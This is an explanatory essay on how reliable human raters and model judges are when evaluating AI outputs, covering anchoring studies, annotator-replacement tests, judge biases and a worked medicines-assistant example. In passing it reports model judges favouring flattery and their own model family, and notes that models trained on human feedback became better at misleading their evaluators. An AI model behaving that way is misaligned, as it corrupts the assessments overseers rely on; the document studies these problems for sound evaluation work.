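A model can suggest the rating itself, rather than list faults, and leave a person to confirm or change it. This risks anchoring, where people's answers shift towards the first one they see. The Greek teachers who stayed too close to the grade in front of them behaved this way.

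Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how AI suggestions affected 410 crowd workers who labelled excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the excerpts came from discussions in New York about health and vaccination. Five people read each of 200 excerpts and chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". A label counted if at least three of the five people picked it. One group worked without help. Other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text with a note that it came from AI, or already highlighted on the form.

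Workers who saw the suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds on each excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for those who worked alone. Part of the increase may have come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The workers with suggestions felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the others.

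Raters who saw GPT-4's suggested labels also adopted most of them. The majority chose 40% of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and between 81% and 87% with them, depending on how the form displayed them. The number of excerpts given the label for people who based their decision on data rose from 4 to 19. A researcher studying why people get vaccinated could draw a different conclusion from the labels chosen with suggestions.

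Schroeder and colleagues then used the workers' labels as reference answers to score GPT-4. They used F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels that it finds, and has a maximum of 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as plain text.

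Some of the suggestions may have been improvements, since a person choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one. The task was subjective and had no answer key, so the experiment can't show which set of labels was better. But the second score isn't an independent check on GPT-4. Llama 3.1's score also rose, from 0.44 to 0.79, when the workers had seen Llama's suggestions. An evaluator who compared the two models using labels made with GPT-4's help would probably give GPT-4 an unfair lead.

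Agreement between raters can't reveal this problem, because suggestions increase agreement too. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose rose from 8% when they worked without suggestions to 38% when the form had already highlighted the labels.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People can protect their judgement by recording it before they see an AI system's assessment. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked 150 people to read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. The statements in each case all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence, so there was a correct answer. Participants also saw an assessment, supposedly from an AI system, which the researchers had made correct in two cases and wrong in the third.

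One group gave its own judgement before seeing the assessment, and the other gave it afterwards:

| | Judged before seeing the assessment | Judged after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the assessment was wrong | 66.2% | 36.8% |
| Correct in both cases when the assessments were right | 35.1% | 63.2% |

The assessments therefore helped when they were right and did harm when they were wrong. Their overall effect on accuracy depends on how often they are right, and an evaluator who already knew that would need human raters less.

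The people who judged first later saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change it. Only 32 of these 74 people (43.2%) then gave the correct answer, which was not significantly different from the 34.2% in the other group when it had the same choice. Another 10 gave the AI's answer, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". The wrong assessment seems to have made people doubt a judgement that many of them had got right.

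In a second experiment with clearer witness statements, 260 people rated guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. When the statements suggested innocence and the AI's assessment suggested guilt, people who judged before seeing the assessment gave an average rating of 18.1, while those who judged after seeing it gave 28.2. Both averages were on the correct side of the scale, but the advice still shifted people's judgments in a case that was meant to be obvious.

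These were laypeople judging criminal cases, so the effect may be larger or smaller for specialists rating AI outputs. An evaluator should still save each person's first rating and use it to measure the system. If the rater then sees a model's verdict and changes their mind, the change can point to an error worth investigating, but it shouldn't overwrite the first rating.

Evaluators can't assume that people will correct even a machine's worst mistakes. In *Putting a human in the loop*, people supervised an algorithm that estimated others' performance. They adjusted 64% of its estimates when the error was small and 60% when it was large, and their average adjustment was 11.3 points for small errors and 9.6 for large ones. Warnings may help somewhat, although they can't show raters which answers are wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that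 warnings reduced how much of an AI system's bias laypeople adopted in a simulated medical task.

### Model judges as another kind of rater

Replacing human raters with a model judge removes the risk that they will anchor on its suggestions. But the judge can also miss errors or favour a particular style, so it needs the same tests as a human rater. These include measuring, for each system, how often the judge approves good outputs and how often it approves bad ones. The evaluator can then use those two rates to correct the judge's raw approval rate for that system.

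Model judges have done well on some narrow tasks. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, the model o3-mini scored AI-written clinical summaries using a form that earlier research had validated for human raters. Its scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with human scores (1 is perfect agreement), and each evaluation took 22 seconds. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* describes a judge that closely reproduced physicians' ratings of AI answers to patients' questions about medical procedures. Its developers propose using it to screen answers and pass the uncertain or risky ones to clinicians, and they warn against treating it as equivalent to a physician. Both judges worked with detailed clinical criteria, so the results don't show that a model could judge medical advice in general.

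Raw agreement with people can make a judge look better than it is. In the comparison by Mikhailov and colleagues, the best of twelve judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave the same verdict as the human annotators 68.8% of the time. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched them 66.0% of the time. The figures are close because the annotators called 94.6% of pairs equally safe and 72.4% equally truthful. Gemini's advantage was much clearer on macro-F1, which weights the three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie) equally. It scored 49.4 out of 100, compared with 28.3 for always giving the most common verdict.

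Asking the judges to explain their verdicts didn't consistently bring those verdicts closer to the human annotators'. Mikhailov and colleagues found that judges could give reasons that fitted their verdicts even when the annotators disagreed. A coherent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is right. A majority vote among the five best judges scored 48.9, slightly below Gemini alone, perhaps because the judges often made the same mistakes.

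### The alternative annotator test

Even a good human rater disagrees with colleagues some of the time, so it isn't obvious how closely a model judge should match people. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, address this by asking whether the judge fits in with a group of human raters about as well as the group's own members do. The test has six steps:

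1. At least three people rate the same random sample of about 50 to 100 outputs, and so does the model judge.
2. The evaluator sets one person's ratings aside and compares both that person and the judge with the remaining people on every output.
3. The evaluator calculates two shares: how often the judge matched the others at least as well as the person did, and how often the person matched them at least as well as the judge did. A tie counts towards both.
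4. A statistical test checks whether the judge's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance ε. The allowance reflects the savings from using a model.
5. The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 4 for each person and corrects the results for the number of tests.
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

In their experiments, Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. With an allowance of 0.2, a judge can pass even if it is worse than the experts.

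Suppose three specialists and a model judge rate 100 outputs, and the evaluator sets one specialist aside. The specialist matches the other two better on 18 outputs, the judge does so on 10, and they tie on 72. The specialist's share is 0.90 and the judge's is 0.82, a difference of 0.08. For each output, the evaluator records 1 if the specialist did better, −1 if the judge did and 0 for a tie. These values have a standard deviation of 0.526, so the test statistic is

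t = (0.08 − 0.20) / (0.526 / √100) = −2.28

The corresponding p-value is about 0.012, so the judge wins against this specialist even though it matches the other specialists less often than this one does. If it gets the same result against the other two, it still passes after correction for multiple tests. An evaluator who can't accept a somewhat worse rater should choose a smaller allowance before looking at the results.

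Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one version of the prompt, but results varied even within a dataset. On photographs of skin lesions, all the models tested could replace people on questions about colour, but they performed poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. An evaluator should therefore test each criterion separately, because an overall pass could hide a failure on the most important one.

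### A version for changing panels

The original test requires the same people to rate every output, which is often impractical with crowd workers. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of outputs, picks three human ratings for each and replaces one with the judge's. It then compares agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) in the all-human panel with agreement in the mixed panel. The judge passes if the test can rule out an increase in disagreement of more than 10%. For example, if the human panel's alpha is 0.60, its disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's alpha may be at most 0.04 lower.

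Omar and colleagues tested 18 models as judges on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35.3%). Every model tested passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on persuasion, hate speech or loneliness. On the loneliness data, the human panel's alpha was 0.90, and replacing one of the three ratings with a model's reduced it to 0.61 or lower.

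The pass rate rose to 47.3% when the researchers counted the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination. Some of this increase may be due to luck, so an evaluator who tries several prompts should test the best one again on new outputs.

A pass means little when people barely agree with one another. If one of three raters starts answering at random, only one of the three pairs of raters still agrees more than by chance, so alpha falls by about two-thirds. The test tolerates this whenever

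(2/3)α < 0.1(1 − α)

which is true if alpha is below about 0.13. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a random judge never passed when human agreement was above 0.1 but began to pass below that level. They recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell short of this.

### Errors that people and models share

Both versions of the test compare the judge with people instead of with the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical ratings, a judge gets a perfect score on their comparison measure by always giving the majority's answer, even when the majority is wrong.

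Suppose three tax advisers all approve an answer that mistakenly uses last year's allowance. A judge that also approves the answer agrees with the remaining two advisers, whichever one the evaluator sets aside. A judge that spots the mistake disagrees with both and loses the comparison. If the advisers share many such errors, the more accurate judge may fail while the less accurate one passes.

The test works better when people are usually right. One of the datasets that Omar and colleagues used consists of pictures of everyday objects and animals, so the correct answers are known. The average person labelled 94% of the pictures correctly. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence for tasks that most people can do, but it doesn't apply to wrong answers that sound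 convincing. For those, the evaluator still has to measure the judge against known answers.

A judge can also pass while ignoring a minority. In simulations where two groups held different opinions, judges that followed the larger group usually passed. Omar and colleagues advise running the test separately within each group when the evaluator wants to represent both.

### Length, jargon and a judge's own relatives

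Model judges can have stronger biases than the people they replace. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to create pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they had three people judge each of 100 pairs, then compared the majority's choices with those of reward models and prompted model judges.

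Averaged over the five features, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Reward models disagreed with the majority most on jargon and vagueness, at more than 50%, and prompted judges disagreed most on length and vagueness. Prompted judges also chose the more flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Some of this conflict is noise. A second panel of three people would also have disagreed with the first, especially where the two answers were about equally good, so 39.4% overstates the models' bias. But noise can't explain why the judges chose flattery so consistently when people were evenly split. The models and people agreed much more about lists, where reward models conflicted with the majority about 15% of the time.

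Part of the bias may come from human ratings. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the data behind the reward models. People had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one of the two answers contained it, and the answer with a structured format 65.5% of the time when only one had it. A model trained on such choices can turn a slight tendency into a strong one. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost reduced the conflict only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

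Mikhailov and colleagues also found that ten of their twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than people did. When they paired judges with answers from the same model family, the judge favored the related model in nine of the twelve pairings. If an evaluator uses a GPT model to compare GPT with Claude, this preference could decide a close contest. A judge from a third family is safer, although it still needs a matched-version test for length and style.

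### Dividing the work between a judge and people

A judge that isn't accurate enough to replace people can still save them time, provided they review the outputs it rejects and a sample of those it accepts. Suppose a judge screens 1,000 answers and rejects 80, and people review those 80 and a random 100 of the 920 it accepted. If three of the 100 are wrong, the judge has probably missed about 28 wrong answers in total, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 78.

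The reviewers shouldn't know which answers the judge rejected, because they may anchor on its verdict. The evaluator can hide the verdicts by mixing the 80 rejected answers with the 100 accepted ones. This requires 180 reviews instead of 1,000, so the evaluator can give the reviewers the sources and enough time to read them.

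## Which uses are suitable, with one decision worked through

The table below shows when human ratings are enough. "Adequate" means that an evaluator can rely on ratings from the right people if they judge blind and answer a clear question. "Adequate after testing" means that raters must first show that they catch enough errors in outputs with known answers. "Unsuitable alone" means that the evaluator also needs other evidence, such as exam results or the results of running the code.

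| Use | Target | Suitable raters | Main danger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and taste | Whether the audience likes the output | People from that audience | Asking people who won't use the system | Adequate |
| Offensiveness | Whether people take offence | Members of each group concerned | An average hides the group that objects | Adequate |
| Translation | Faithful and fluent text | Professional translators with the original | Hurried or untrained raters miss errors | Adequate after testing |
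| Summaries of long documents | The source supports every claim | People with the source and time to check each claim | One false claim slips through in a good summary | Adequate after testing |
| Code | The code works and is secure | Programmers, for readability | Code passes a few simple checks and fails later | Unsuitable alone |
| Health advice, correctness | The answer is right for this patient | Clinicians with sources | Errors sound convincing | Adequate after testing |
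| Health advice, effect | Patients act safely | None | Patients misread or ignore correct advice | Unsuitable alone |
| Tutoring | What students can later do without help | Students, for enjoyment only | An easy lesson feels more effective | Unsuitable alone |
| Forecasts and research proposals | What happens when someone tries them | Specialists, for making a shortlist | Promising ideas fail in practice | Unsuitable alone |
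| Work beyond the raters' competence | Correctness | None, until they have a way to check it | Raters approve convincing errors | Unsuitable alone |

The stakes affect how strict the test should be. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* accepts that users' preferences can be the main measure for a consumer writing assistant, but calls for experts for a medical advice assistant. Stakes can also differ within a single row of the table. Translators who are good enough for menus may not be good enough for consent forms, because a mistranslated menu may spoil a dinner, while a mistranslated consent form may lead a patient to agree to the wrong operation.

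### Health advice

Laypeople often accept medical answers that doctors doubt. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a telemedicine site and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians said whether each AI answer was accurate, with "yes", "maybe" or "no". The researchers selected 30 AI answers of high accuracy, 30 of low accuracy and 30 answers by doctors. In one experiment, 96 people each read ten of these answers without knowing who had written them:

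| Source of the answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The low-accuracy answers did about as well as the doctors' answers on all three measures. However, "low accuracy" didn't always mean wrong. An answer that got one "yes" and three "maybes" from the physicians fell into this group, so the 87% is not a false approval rate.

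The physicians may also have been too harsh. Three of the four later rated the doctors' answers as well, knowing which answers came from AI, and scored the AI answers significantly lower for accuracy than the doctors'. Six other physicians, who didn't know the sources, found no significant difference. The two groups may have had different standards, but the result casts some doubt on the original labels. Shekar and colleagues' participants were also only imagining being the patient. The study is good evidence that laypeople are poor at noticing doubtful medical answers, but it can't show how often they would accept a dangerous one.

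Experts can judge whether advice is correct, but people may still not benefit from it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website.

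When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the best response 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the best response less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the best response about as often as the people who used the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

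Some of the loss happened because users didn't tell the models everything they needed to know. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations, so many users must have seen a relevant suggestion and left it out of their answer. A doctor who had rated only the models' answers to the full scenarios would have noticed neither problem.

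Users' opinions didn't reveal the problem either. After the experiment, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes, even though they had been worse at naming relevant conditions. The other two groups' willingness didn't differ significantly from the control group's. The question was about language models in general, so the answers are only indirect evidence of how people would rate a particular conversation.

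Bean and colleagues also replaced the human users with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their success on a scenario didn't predict how well people did on it. The experiment used invented cases and models from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but only a test with real users can show whether that leads to better decisions.

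### Tutoring

Students know whether they enjoyed a lesson, but they can be wrong about how much they learned. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019), Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues randomly divided 149 physics students at Harvard into two groups for two classes. In the first class, one group tried to solve problems together before the instructor explained the solution, while the other listened to a lecture with the same handouts and solutions. The groups swapped methods for the second class, which covered a different topic. After each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class" and took a 12-question test written by someone who hadn't seen the teaching materials.

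Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after active classes than after lectures, but their feeling of learning was 0.56 standard deviations lower. If both measures follow a normal distribution, the average student in an active class scored higher than about 68% of students in a lecture, but had a weaker feeling of learning than about 71% of them. A college that chose between the methods by students' ratings would have picked lectures, despite the lower test scores. Deslauriers and colleagues think that students took the extra effort of active classes as a sign that they were learning less. An AI tutor that gives clear explanations immediately might gain the same unfair advantage in ratings over one that makes students try first, although the experiment didn't involve AI.

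Students don't always underrate active teaching. In a survey reported in *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, 67.5% of students in classes with a lot of group activity felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in lecture-based classes. But in a randomised trial reported in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, students felt they had learned more in the active sessions. These students had at least a bachelor's degree and a year of medical school, which may have made them better judges of their own learning. Evaluators therefore can't correct students' ratings by adding a fixed amount for harder lessons.

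A large trial of AI in university courses also found a gap between ratings and learning. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) helped instructors design AI tools for their own classes, including tutors, practice exercises and role-play. They randomly assigned 55 classes, with 7,200 students in total, to get their tools immediately or a term later, then compared how much each group's results had changed from earlier terms. Scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59), while satisfaction in course evaluations changed by −0.11 standard deviations (−0.31 to 0.10).

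A university that looked only at its course evaluations would have seen no sign that the tools worked. The interval doesn't rule out a small rise in satisfaction, though, and the evaluations asked about the course or instructor, not the AI. In a separate survey of students who had used the tools, 16 times as many said the tools had improved their educational experience as said they had made it worse. But only 2,019 of the 4,898 students replied, and their answers don't show how much they learned.

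Expert tutors can judge a lesson plan, but a better plan doesn't necessarily produce more learning. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested AI and human tutors with 2,383 students on questions like those in the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. Participants took a practice test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, then took a second test without help. After adjustment for first scores, people with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 8.21). They improved by 0.58 points less than people with human tutors (90% interval from 2.18 points less to 1.03 points more).

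Separately, 51 expert tutors compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems in 2,028 reviews. They clearly preferred some models to others, yet some of the low-ranked models still produced gains similar to those of human tutors. Northcutt and colleagues suspect that fast replies helped, because students sent more messages to faster tutors. The experts may also have noticed real differences in teaching that were too small for the tests to detect. Handshake AI, the company behind the study, also funded it. The researchers measured only immediate gains, so they can't say whether the better lesson plans would have helped students remember more a month later.

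Tutors' approval of an AI system's messages can also coincide with learning. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, 2025) describes a trial with 165 pupils at five UK secondary schools, in which tutors supervised an AI system that wrote messages to pupils on a mathematics platform. The tutors approved 76.4% of the messages with almost no changes, and pupils taught this way did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. But the tutors revised the other messages before sending them, so the trial doesn't show how well pupils would have done with the AI system alone.

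### An invented example: a medicines assistant

Suppose a health service has an AI assistant that answers patients' questions about their medicines. The assistant writes 4,000 answers a day, of which about 200 are seriously wrong. The service wants someone to approve each answer before the patient sees it, and also wants to know whether the tone is right.

Patients can judge the tone. The service asks people of different ages, with different illnesses, whether the answers feel respectful and easy to read.

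The service also hopes volunteer patients can check whether answers are correct, because pharmacists are expensive. To find out, it tests both groups on 300 answers. Two senior pharmacists, who won't be rating, confirm that all 300 are correct and then write a serious error into 60 of them, each based on a mistake the assistant has made. One patient and one pharmacist judge each answer, and no rater judges more than a few. Patients see only the question and the answer, while pharmacists can also look up the patient's other medicines and the official product information.

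Before the test, the service decides that a group will pass only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of errors it catches is at least 75%.

| | Patients | Pharmacists with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 21 of 60 (35%) | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| 95% confidence interval | 24% to 48% | 80% to 95% |
| False approval rate | 65% | 10% |
| Serious errors missed per day, out of 200 | about 130 | about 20 |
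| Result | Fail | Pass |

These intervals come from Wilson's formula, which is more accurate than the simpler one for small samples and for shares close to 0% or 100%:

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of errors caught, n is the number of errors in the test, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For the pharmacists, this gives

(0.932 ± 0.082) / 1.064 = 0.80 to 0.95

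Setting the rule in advance prevents the service from lowering its standards when it sees how much cheaper the patients would be. Using the lower end of the interval means a group has to catch at least 52 of the 60 errors, which is hard to do by luck. Raters who catch 75% of errors on average would pass only about 2% of the time, while raters who catch 90% would pass about 86% of the time.

When experts are scarce, *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* suggests having them check about 50 to 100 outputs and using the results to correct a larger set of cheaper ratings. But a random sample of 100 of this assistant's answers would contain only about five serious errors.

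The service also has to count the sound answers that raters reject, since a rater who rejected everything would catch every error. The pharmacists wrongly rejected 12 of the 240 sound answers, or 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 9%. At that rate, they would hold back about 190 of the 3,800 sound answers each day, along with the 180 wrong answers they catch. Patients would wait longer for those 190 answers, and someone would have to review all 370 rejections. Before the test, the service should also set a limit on how many sound answers raters can reject.

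The test doesn't show why the pharmacists did better, because they had both more knowledge and better sources. If the service wanted to know whether patients could do the job with the same sources, it would have to test that separately.

### Are 20 missed errors a day tolerable?

The pharmacists passed, but the 75% rule would have allowed raters to miss as many as 50 errors a day. Even 20 missed errors a day may be too many, depending on what happens to the patients who receive the faulty answers. If one missed error in a hundred puts someone in hospital, 20 a day would cause about 73 hospital admissions a year. The service should compare that with the harm to patients who, without the assistant, would wait for a phone call or guess.

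The estimate of 20 missed errors a day is uncertain, since the confidence interval for the catch rate corresponds to a range of about 9 to 40. Errors were also more common in the test (one answer in five) than in real use (one in 20). If pharmacists become less watchful when errors are rare and catch only 80%, they will miss 40 a day.

Suppose the service decides that it can accept at most 10 missed errors a day. Raters then have to catch at least

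1 − 10/200 = 95%

of errors. The original test is too small to show this, because even a perfect score of 60 out of 60 would give a lower limit of only 94%. The service would need at least 73 errors in the test, and the pharmacists would have to catch them all.

A second pharmacist could check every answer that the first one approves. If their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 1% of errors, or two a day. But pharmacists may tend to miss the same errors. If the second pharmacist would also miss four of the six errors that got through in the test, about 13 a day would still reach patients. The service should look at those six errors before paying for a second check. If most of them are omitted warnings about pregnancy, it could send all questions from pregnant patients straight to a pharmacist instead.

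### Why the service still needs a trial

Even if the pharmacists caught every error, the service wouldn't know how patients use the system. A patient might forget to mention one of her medicines, or read "one tablet twice a day" and take two tablets at once. Participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment often failed to use correct suggestions, and no expert could have predicted how often from the suggestions alone.

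The service could randomly offer the assistant to some patients while others continue to use leaflets and a phone line. After a month, interviewers who don't know which patients had the assistant would check how everyone is taking their medicines. If 10% of patients normally make a serious mistake and the service wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 5%, each group needs about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.05² = 431 patients

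The pharmacists' ratings still help the service decide whether the assistant is safe enough to test on patients. During the trial, pharmacists should continue to approve every answer.

The service can also ask patients in the trial how satisfied they are. If the most satisfied patients make just as many mistakes as the others, it will know not to use satisfaction as a sign of safety later.

### If the ratings will train the assistant

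The verdicts change if the service uses the ratings to train the assistant. Patients' ratings of tone are adequate for choosing between two greetings, but an assistant trained on them may learn to leave out alarming side effects because patients prefer reassuring answers. The service would need pharmacists to check for missing warnings before and after training.

It shouldn't use the patients' judgements of correctness for training, because that would reward 65% of serious errors. The pharmacists' judgements are much better, but training on them would still reward the 10% of errors that pharmacists miss. This could make such errors more common, just as models trained on human feedback became better at misleading their evaluators in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

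Suppose training reduces the number of serious errors from 200 to 120 a day, but the remaining errors are harder to spot and pharmacists catch only 75% of them. The assistant has become more accurate, yet 30 errors a day now reach patients instead of 20. To keep the number at 20, pharmacists would have to catch at least 83% of the new errors. To find out whether they do, the service has to test pharmacists on the new version's mistakes, ideally pharmacists whose ratings it didn't use for training.

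### When to test again

The pharmacists' result applies to one assistant, one group of raters and one range of questions. The service should repeat the test when any of these changes:

- A new model may leave out interactions between medicines where the old one gave wrong doses, so the old test errors would no longer represent the real ones.
- New raters may be less skilled or work faster. If the service hires newly qualified pharmacists, it can't assume that they will also catch 90%.
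- New kinds of question may need different knowledge. Pharmacists who are good at checking advice for adults may miss errors in doses for babies, which often depend on weight.

A change in working conditions can matter just as much. If the service cuts the time pharmacists have for each answer from five minutes to two, it should test them again, even if nothing else has changed.

Each new test needs new errors, because pharmacists may remember the old ones. It also needs enough of them. With 30 errors instead of 60, pharmacists would have to catch 28 to pass under the same rule, and those who still catch 90% would fail about 59% of the time.

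The pharmacists' performance can also decline when nothing obvious has changed. The service can check for this by adding five answers with planted errors to their work each week, while making sure none reaches a patient. After twelve weeks, it will have 60 more results to compare with the first test.
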